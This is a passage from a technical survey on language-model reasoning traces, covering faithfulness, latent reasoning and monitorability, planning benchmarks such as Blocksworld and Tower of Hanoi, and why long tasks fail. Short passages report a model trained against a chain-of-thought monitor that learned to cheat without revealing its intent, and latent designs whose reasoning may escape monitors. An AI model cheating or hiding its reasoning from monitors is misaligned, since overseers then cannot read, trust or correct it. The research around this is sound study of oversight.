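Carlon's results and these maze results are compatible. Carlon and colleagues replaced the text of models that had already learned to use it, whereas the maze models learned from the start that the trace had nothing to do with the answer, so they never came to rely on its content. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after training Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the mazes, so a model already trained on ordinary text can apparently also learn not to rely on the trace's content.

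### Useful text and faithful text

Reasoning text is causally useful if the model would do worse without it, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. The swapped maze traces were useful because models trained to write them found more paths, but they were not faithful, because they described a search through a maze that the model had never been asked to solve. Text can also describe a sound method without affecting the answer, if the model had already reached that answer before writing the text.

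Replacing or editing the text tests whether it is useful, but an effect on the answer doesn't prove that a reader understands the text correctly. If someone changed the 14 in the list of Catalan numbers to 15, the ordinary program would go wrong. The program that adds ten to each number it writes would also go wrong after such a change, even though its list doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

To test faithfulness, researchers check whether the text mentions something they know influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues summarise several such experiments. Turpin and colleagues placed a bias in the worked examples of a prompt, and the models gave plausible explanations that left it out. Chen and colleagues inserted hints into prompts and measured how frequently reasoning models mentioned using them. The rate was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. Text with these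 omissions can still be useful, because a model can calculate with the numbers it writes even if it leaves out why it favoured one answer.

Training can widen this gap. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained under strong pressure against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to cheat without revealing its intention in the text.

Researchers may still be able to read computation that the text doesn't reveal. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 words and numbers that stood out most in a model's activations at the filler tokens, then asked another language model to guess what the first had been working on. The true intermediate values were among the second model's top two guesses in 82–94% of the cases that the first model had answered correctly. The values in these tasks were all easy to name, such as a city or a number. A goal, or an attempt to hide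 something, would be much harder to find this way.

### Memory without words

If a model mainly needs somewhere to put intermediate results, that place doesn't have to be text. Architectures that feed activations back in as input can carry a computation beyond one forward pass, as *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) explains:

- Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a method that Hao and colleagues developed. The model takes the vector from its last layer and uses it as the next input in place of a token.
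- A looped transformer runs the vectors for the whole text through the same layers several times, updating every position each time.
- The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) still writes a token at each step, but it also feeds the last layer's vector back in. The new token acts as a gate that controls how much of each part of that vector passes through.

A vector carries more information than a token and can hold several possibilities at once. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, cite theoretical work showing that Coconut can follow several candidate paths at the same time. The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to monitor in one respect, because it produces ordinary-looking text while some of its working state may travel only in the vectors. *Full-bandwidth transformer* presents the reduced need to put intermediate states into words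 as an advantage.

Xu and Sato compare written and latent reasoning by treating a problem as a circuit. A chain of thought can work out one gate per token, so its steps grow with the number of gates. Coconut and looped transformers can work out all the gates at the same depth together, so their rounds grow only with the circuit's depth. To add eight numbers in pairs, a chain of thought would write seven sums one after another, while a looped transformer could work through three layers of sums, doing all the sums in each layer together.

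Xu and Sato's formal result concerns networks whose numeric precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, n. TCᵏ is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when their size is polynomial and their depth grows as (log n)ᵏ. Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning with about (log n)ᵏ rounds can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a chain of thought with the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof divides the chain into blocks of log n tokens. A circuit of constant depth can compute each block, so a circuit of depth (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ can compute the whole chain. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which theorists believe but haven't proved, latent reasoning can solve more problems in the same number of steps.

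This comparison favours latent reasoning in some ways. The networks' vectors can grow as a fixed power of the input length, and Xu and Sato allow a different network for each length. Each loop also recomputes the whole text, which takes more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a token take similar time on modern hardware, because a model that writes tokens spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Latent reasoning's advantage is also only in efficiency, since a long enough chain of thought can solve these problems too.

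A chain of thought has an advantage over latent reasoning on some counting problems, such as estimating how many ways a map can be coloured under certain rules. An exact count can be intractable, but a model that chooses tokens at random can draw samples and estimate the count well from them. Xu and Sato show that latent reasoning without randomness can't always do this. The advantage seems to come from the random choices rather than the words, so a latent model that also made random choices might share it.

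### Is DiffusionGemma 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1?

Returning vectors to the first layer adds opaque serial depth only if people can't interpret them. The opaque serial depth of Google's DiffusionGemma therefore depends heavily on whether its vectors count as interpretable. The model is based on the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, but it writes text in blocks. Each block begins as random tokens, and the model revises all of them together up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens it predicts are likely there.

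*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of both models for a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

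The largest figure assumes all 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information in the vectors by keeping the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or of only those above 3%. With either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3% were the final token for that position, a similar one, or one that ended up nearby. Many of the eight most likely tokens were harder to interpret, because the model was often almost certain of its first choice and the other seven were nearly arbitrary.

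These results support the lower figure for this model. But weighted blends of tokens don't count as interpretable under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, which would favour the higher figure. Readable states also don't fully explain the reasoning between them, since every token can change at each revision and later words can influence earlier ones. In monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma's reasoning was about as informative as Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only results, could make such vectors much harder to read.

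## Does written reasoning make models better at planning problems?

Researchers designed the star graphs and mazes to isolate particular abilities. Automated planning, a much older branch of computer science, has more varied test problems and programs that solve them without a language model. These problems have clear right and wrong answers and can take hundreds of steps to solve, so they are a good test of what models can plan when they have space to write out their reasoning.

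### A Blocksworld problem and its solution

In classical planning, the planner knows the whole starting state, and every action has only one possible result. Blocksworld, a standard example, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Each of its four actions has preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

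| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on it |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on it | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |

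Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, include a small example in their prompts. Block 1 is on block 4, which is on block 2, and block 3 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 1 and block 4 on block 3. This plan works:

1. Unstack 1 from 4.
2. Put down 1.
3. Unstack 4 from 2.
4. Stack 4 on 3.
5. Pick up 2.
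6. Stack 2 on 1.

Anyone can check the plan by going through the actions in order, confirming each one's preconditions and then updating the state. Step 3, for example, requires an empty hand and nothing on block 4, both of which are true after steps 1 and 2. Researchers normally use a program called VAL for this, so they don't have to judge whether a plan looks plausible.

Finding the plan takes some foresight. After step 1, the hand holds block 1 and could legally stack it on block 3. But block 4 has to go on block 3, so block 1 would have to move again. No plan is shorter than six steps, because blocks 1, 2 and 4 all have to move and each move takes two actions.

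### PlanBench scores from GPT-3 to o1

From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used problems like this to test claims that language models could plan. Their benchmark, introduced in *PlanBench* (2022), eventually included 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. The early scores are now outdated, but they explain why many researchers concluded that models couldn't plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by the same group, reports that GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM did poorly, while people in a preliminary test found the shortest plan 70% of the time. GPT-4 also fell short on most of the benchmark's tests.

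The group also disguised the problems. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same structure but replaces the familiar names, and another version uses random names. The changes make no difference to an ordinary planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of names, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), both from the same group, compare earlier models with o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

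| Version of the 600 problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | A few percent | 52.8% |
| Random names | 0% | 37.3% |

The gain is large, but OpenAI changed the training as well as the amount of writing, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the text. o1-preview's accuracy also dropped quickly on 110 harder Blocksworld problems. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every disguised problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took nearly two minutes on average when the names were random.

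### Can worked examples teach a model to plan?

Wei and colleagues had improved models' arithmetic by putting worked examples in the prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether such examples teach a model a method it can use on larger problems. In their simplest test, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20 blocks. None of the three models they tested had been trained the way o1 was.

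| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| The problem and "let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Examples explaining why each action is allowed | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples of a method for building one stack | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

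Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks solves any Blocksworld problem. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

Accuracy fell steeply once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, although the same steps work at any height. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure. They also claim that only the narrowest prompt came close to a large improvement. Their results don't support this claim, since the general Blocksworld method did nearly as well with two of the models and better with Claude 3 Opus, so the failure on taller stacks is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

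Stechly and colleagues found the same weakness outside planning. When models had to join the last letters of a list of words, examples helped them produce the right letters, but on longer lists they put the letters in the wrong order or gave the wrong number of them. In another test, the models solved all 118 possible one-digit sums correctly but still failed on long expressions built from them. Stechly and colleagues take this to mean that accumulating errors did not cause the failures. But errors could still have accumulated, because a model that can add 3 and 5 in isolation may pick the wrong pair of numbers from a long expression.

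### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a similar case against models trained to reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge gradually:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
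- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a single row swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking problem.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning on and off, and two related DeepSeek models, one with written reasoning and one without. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the models with reasoning did clearly better, even when the others could spend the same number of tokens on several separate attempts. The advantage at that size therefore didn't come just from producing more text. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

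Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems beyond a certain complexity.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributes the models' failures to the design of Apple's experiment. Lists of moves for the Tower of Hanoi become extremely long, and one model stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple's team counted those cases as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they almost always got it right, though he ran too few trials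 for a precise result. The paper credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around the 40th move. Shojaee and colleagues also rejected programs as answers because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a maths exam may require students to solve integrals by hand.

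Lawsen was right about the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but the token limit can't explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. He estimates about ten tokens per move, so a full solution for eight disks takes roughly 2,550 tokens. Stopping early also doesn't explain an illegal move the model makes before it stops.

### 1,023 moves with almost no search

To move ten disks, a player has to move the top nine out of the way, move the largest disk, then put the nine back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

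M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

This gives 3 moves for two disks, 7 for three and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 for ten. At Lawsen's ten tokens per move, the ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit.

But these moves require almost no choices. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk makes the 512 odd-numbered moves, always in the same direction around the pegs. The other 511 moves are forced, because on each of those turns only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. The player only has to decide which way the smallest disk goes first, and that depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even.

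The Tower of Hanoi therefore measures a model's planning horizon much less than its execution horizon, which is the number of steps it can carry out reliably when it knows the procedure. This also explains why supplying the algorithm didn't help. The models that wrote correct programs for Lawsen already knew the method but had difficulty applying it hundreds of times in a row.

Later experiments support this interpretation. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for choosing the disk at each move and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that fits the accumulation of small random errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system that divided the work into small pieces completed without a mistake the twenty-disk puzzle, which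 needs 1,048,575 moves.

A list of moves is also a poor scratchpad for this puzzle because it doesn't show which disks are on which peg, so the model has to work that out from all the earlier moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small Qwen model, running without a chain of thought, that moved disk 5 onto the smaller disk 3 at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. Its output ended at move 63 with the claim that every disk had arrived, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. *LEAD* (2026) prompts models to write the position after each move as well, which also lets researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

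Slips in execution don't account for every failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Hanoi and River Crossing tests, and The Decoder reports that on the Tower of Hanoi its models often cycled through legal moves without getting closer to the goal. A model applying the simple rule wouldn't cycle in this way.

River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence of weak planning. Its solution takes only 11 moves, but each crossing requires choosing the passengers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle, yet it almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which needs 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

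*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, was among the articles that took Apple's side. It pointed out that a computer program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957, but conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Those mistakes don't show that people can't plan, and the same caution should apply to models.

### Current models against planning programs

The best models now solve much harder problems than those in PlanBench. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and planning programs on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, elevators, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes and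 8 GiB of memory per problem.

| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved more of the ordinary problems than any of the programs, including two winners from the 2023 competition. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Kambhampati and colleagues claimed in 2024 that language models cannot produce correct plans without outside help. These results contradict that claim, as well as the expectation that models will fail when names are disguised.

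Some narrower claims still hold. Any valid plan counts as a solution to these problems, but Corrêa and colleagues say that planning programs keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. The models also use far more computing power than planning programs do. GPT-4.1, which doesn't have the reasoning training of the newer models, solved almost none of the problems.

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning. This is likely, because the prompt asked only for the plan. GPT-4.1 therefore probably wrote little else, while GPT-5 could reason first. But the two models differ in other ways, and a fairer test would vary only how a model answers, as Shojaee and colleagues did by switching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on and off.

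Tools can partly substitute for reasoning text. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares answering a logic puzzle in one go with making moves one by one and having a program check the board for broken rules. The second approach raised the success rate by as much as 30 percentage points for a model that didn't reason in text. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on gained much less, going from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles.

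Large puzzles remain difficult without such help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and still found limits as the puzzles grew.

### Do models retrieve plans or search for them?

Kambhampati's group argued that language models plan by approximate retrieval, which means producing something that resembles plans in their training data. If so, a model should fail when the names in a problem are changed or the problem is larger than the examples it was trained on. This was largely true of models from 2022 to early 2024, but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 94% as many problems with random names as with ordinary ones.

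Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. If remembering those domains explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much less there than in the four it never recognised. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

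On the opposing view, models use written reasoning to work through a problem step by step. Bohnet and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems that resemble star graphs, with the table at the centre and each tower of blocks as a branch. The prompt lists the blocks in scrambled order, so the model has to work out which blocks are above the one it needs. In their main tests, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The shortest plan then has a simple formula:

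length = 2 × (total number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

In one problem, block 3 has to go on block 16. Seven blocks sit above block 3 and three above block 16. The shortest plan takes two steps for each of these ten blocks and two more for block 3, which makes 22 steps. In a summary of its reasoning, the model traces each tower upwards, lists the blocks to remove and then writes out the actions. Across its successful plans, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, so this problem would take roughly 1,000 tokens.

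That ratio suggests that the model works through the plan in text rather than producing it all at once. It is much weaker evidence that the model searches among alternative plans. In these problems, clearing each tower and then stacking the goal blocks never leads to a dead end, so a model that uses this method doesn't need to explore alternatives. Even without search, writing out and checking a plan would take tokens in proportion to its length. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply be repeating a pattern, and Google provides only summaries of the model's reasoning.

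Gemini could still solve large problems when they were rewritten as changes to an abstract graph, without any mention of blocks or towers, so it wasn't relying on the familiar vocabulary alone. It began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, compared with more than 100 in the original form.

When each tower held two goal blocks, Gemini still found a valid plan about 58% of the time. But only 10% of its attempts gave the shortest plan, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think it resorted to a cruder method. Even with one goal block per tower, only 21% of attempts gave the shortest plan, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that its successful plans were nearly always optimal. Their claim that Gemini outperforms planning programs also depends on limiting those programs to 60 seconds, far less than the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

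Both sets of results suggest a third possibility, that a model remembers a general method and uses the text to apply it to a particular problem. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini put all the blocks on the table and rebuild the towers from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach earlier models this method through examples. The method involves little search, but it requires more than retrieving a finished plan, because the model has to keep track of hundreds of blocks in an arrangement it has never seen.

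Sokoban is a better test of search because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On two domains with more repetitive plans, making sandwiches and collecting spanners, Gemini solved 89 of 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53.

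## Why do long tasks fail when each step is easy?

The reasoning models that failed on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi had the procedure for solving it, but a small chance of error at every step is enough to make a long task fail.

### The execution-horizon formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes on different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or pᴴ. To find the execution horizon at a success rate s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

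H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The horizon, or the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the step accuracy. At a step accuracy of 99%, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | Chance of completing 255 steps | Chance of completing 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 8% | under 0.01% |
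| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% | 90% |

The last two columns correspond to the Tower of Hanoi with eight and ten disks. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. A model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% horizon of 69 steps but an 80% horizon of only 22.

When a model's accuracy on each step is close to 100%, halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks tiny on such a test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

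### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Their prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named one or more words, and the model had to add their values to a running total. The task tested only execution, because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary). In their sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32, so the totals after these four words are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

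Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first total right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy must have fallen along the way.

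Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step almost perfectly. Having a smaller model answer several times and taking the majority answer helped only slightly.

The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined when they had to add each new number to their previous total, and declined faster when they also had to look the number up. Keeping track of the state therefore seems to be the main difficulty. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that inserting extra text into the context hurt a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step far more than it hurt the model's processing of the current item.

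### How a written mistake spreads

The running total is a small scratchpad. It saves the model from adding up all the earlier values again, but it also carries errors forward. If a model writes 67 instead of 57 after "coach" and makes no further mistakes, its next two totals will be 3 and −29, and every later total will be ten too high.

Sinha and colleagues found that written mistakes also make new mistakes more likely. They measured whether a model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, going from 67 to 3 counted as correct if the amount to add was −64. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

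Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so a long context by itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

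Long tasks probably fail partly because training teaches models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list with many wrong totals is more likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt.

Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because until then the history contains no errors. So it doesn't shorten the execution horizon as the formula defines it, but it makes recovery harder when a task can still be completed after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in other researchers' notes on failed runs by agents, which are models that take actions with tools. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates,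 since an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't find a better action.

### What written reasoning changes

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn as a new problem. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

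Even when asked to think step by step, Gemma 3 models did worse after a history of errors. However, they also had their earlier reasoning in context, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Showing a model only the most recent turns did help. This works for a running total because the next total depends only on the last one, but other tasks may need older information. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes having the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, and stresses that the model must do this before its performance degrades.

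Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add the values of more than six words without reasoning. Among the models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

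A shallow network can add many numbers in parallel, so the failures without reasoning don't show that the task exceeds the models' depth. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrix multiplication, which theorists believe requires more depth as the chain grows. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. A chain of two needs little depth, so the models probably had enough depth but lacked a method for multiplying the matrices in one pass.

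Removing a model's earlier reasoning from its context can also hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call and rearrange them after each of 64 rounds. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers. It rarely succeeded without that reasoning.

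Those 21 successes would correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.8%. But another 71 runs produced no code, some because the researchers aborted them during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the step accuracy to about 99.2%.

The model also failed when Pai and Xian moved the same reasoning from its special channel into an ordinary message. They conclude that the channel serves as the model's working memory. Another explanation may be that the model learned to use reasoning from that channel, so the same words elsewhere are unfamiliar input.

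### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes the system that solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi in late 2025. The system avoids a long history by making a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks, and returns the next move and the new arrangement. An earlier mistake could affect a later call only through the information that call receives.

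For each move, the system collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. In the actual run, every move was correct.

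The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call had to make several moves, the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because a whole sequence is much less likely to be correct than a single move. The method therefore depends on dividing the task into very small steps.

The researchers divided the task themselves. They put the strategy in the prompt, limited each call to one move, and decided what it should pass to the next. The experiment shows that voting can make models extremely reliable at following a known procedure, but it doesn't test whether a model can plan a million moves ahead. In a preliminary extension, models also proposed ways to divide a task and voted on them, and the researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

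### When mistakes are not independent

Voting works only if repeated attempts don't keep producing the same wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini largely met this condition. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. During the full solution, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

*LEAD* found a much more serious case in Checkers Jumping, where each call again made one move with a known strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but on the larger puzzles it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the result worse. If the right answer has a 40% chance and competes with one wrong answer, it wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time with a ten-vote lead. With 12 pieces of each colour, the puzzle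 takes only 168 moves, yet o4-mini with voting solved it in 16% of attempts.

To get past these moves, *LEAD* restores some context. If the first votes disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the one before it. The system discards sequences that contradict moves it has already made, then takes a vote on the current move. This raised the success rate to 56%. Looking ahead can reveal a bad move because the later moves stop working. In GPT-5.2's sequences, a correct first move also made the later ones much more accurate. Correct text can therefore improve the next step, so a system that isolates every step loses this benefit while avoiding the harmful influence of old mistakes.

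Pai and Xian found another repeated error. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the MD5 calculation. Independent errors would be very unlikely to affect the same eight rounds so often.

Uneven errors can make the formula overestimate or underestimate the completion rate. For a 100-step task with an average step accuracy of 99%, the formula predicts that a model will complete 37% of runs. A model that always gets one particular step wrong and the rest right has that average, but it never completes the task. A model that makes ten mistakes in each of ten runs and none in another 90 has the same average, but it completes 90% of the runs. Self-conditioning can produce the second pattern, because one mistake leads to others in the same run.

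### Checking and recovery

The formula also assumes that no mistakes are repaired. If a check caught and repaired 90% of them in time, a model with 99% step accuracy would be left with mistakes on 0.1% of steps. Its 50% horizon would rise from 69 steps to 693, as much as if its own error rate had fallen tenfold.

Models do not yet check themselves reliably enough for us to count on such gains. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each turn, the Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, and accuracy was on average about 43% lower on the longest than on the shortest. Giving credit when a model corrected a wrong first answer made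 almost no difference.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of three models in which the strongest corrected 16.7% of its own errors and the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8%. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find. But the strongest model started with 94% accuracy and GPT-3.5 with 66%, so the strongest would still have far fewer errors left after correction. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found no simple trade-off between completing long chains of tasks and recovering from errors. GPT-5 did best at both, while some smaller models recovered well despite completing shorter chains.

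A separate model that checks an agent's steps has a similar problem with long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the runs, their ability to find the first error fell more than their ability to judge individual steps. Finding the first error matters most for recovery because later steps may depend on that error.

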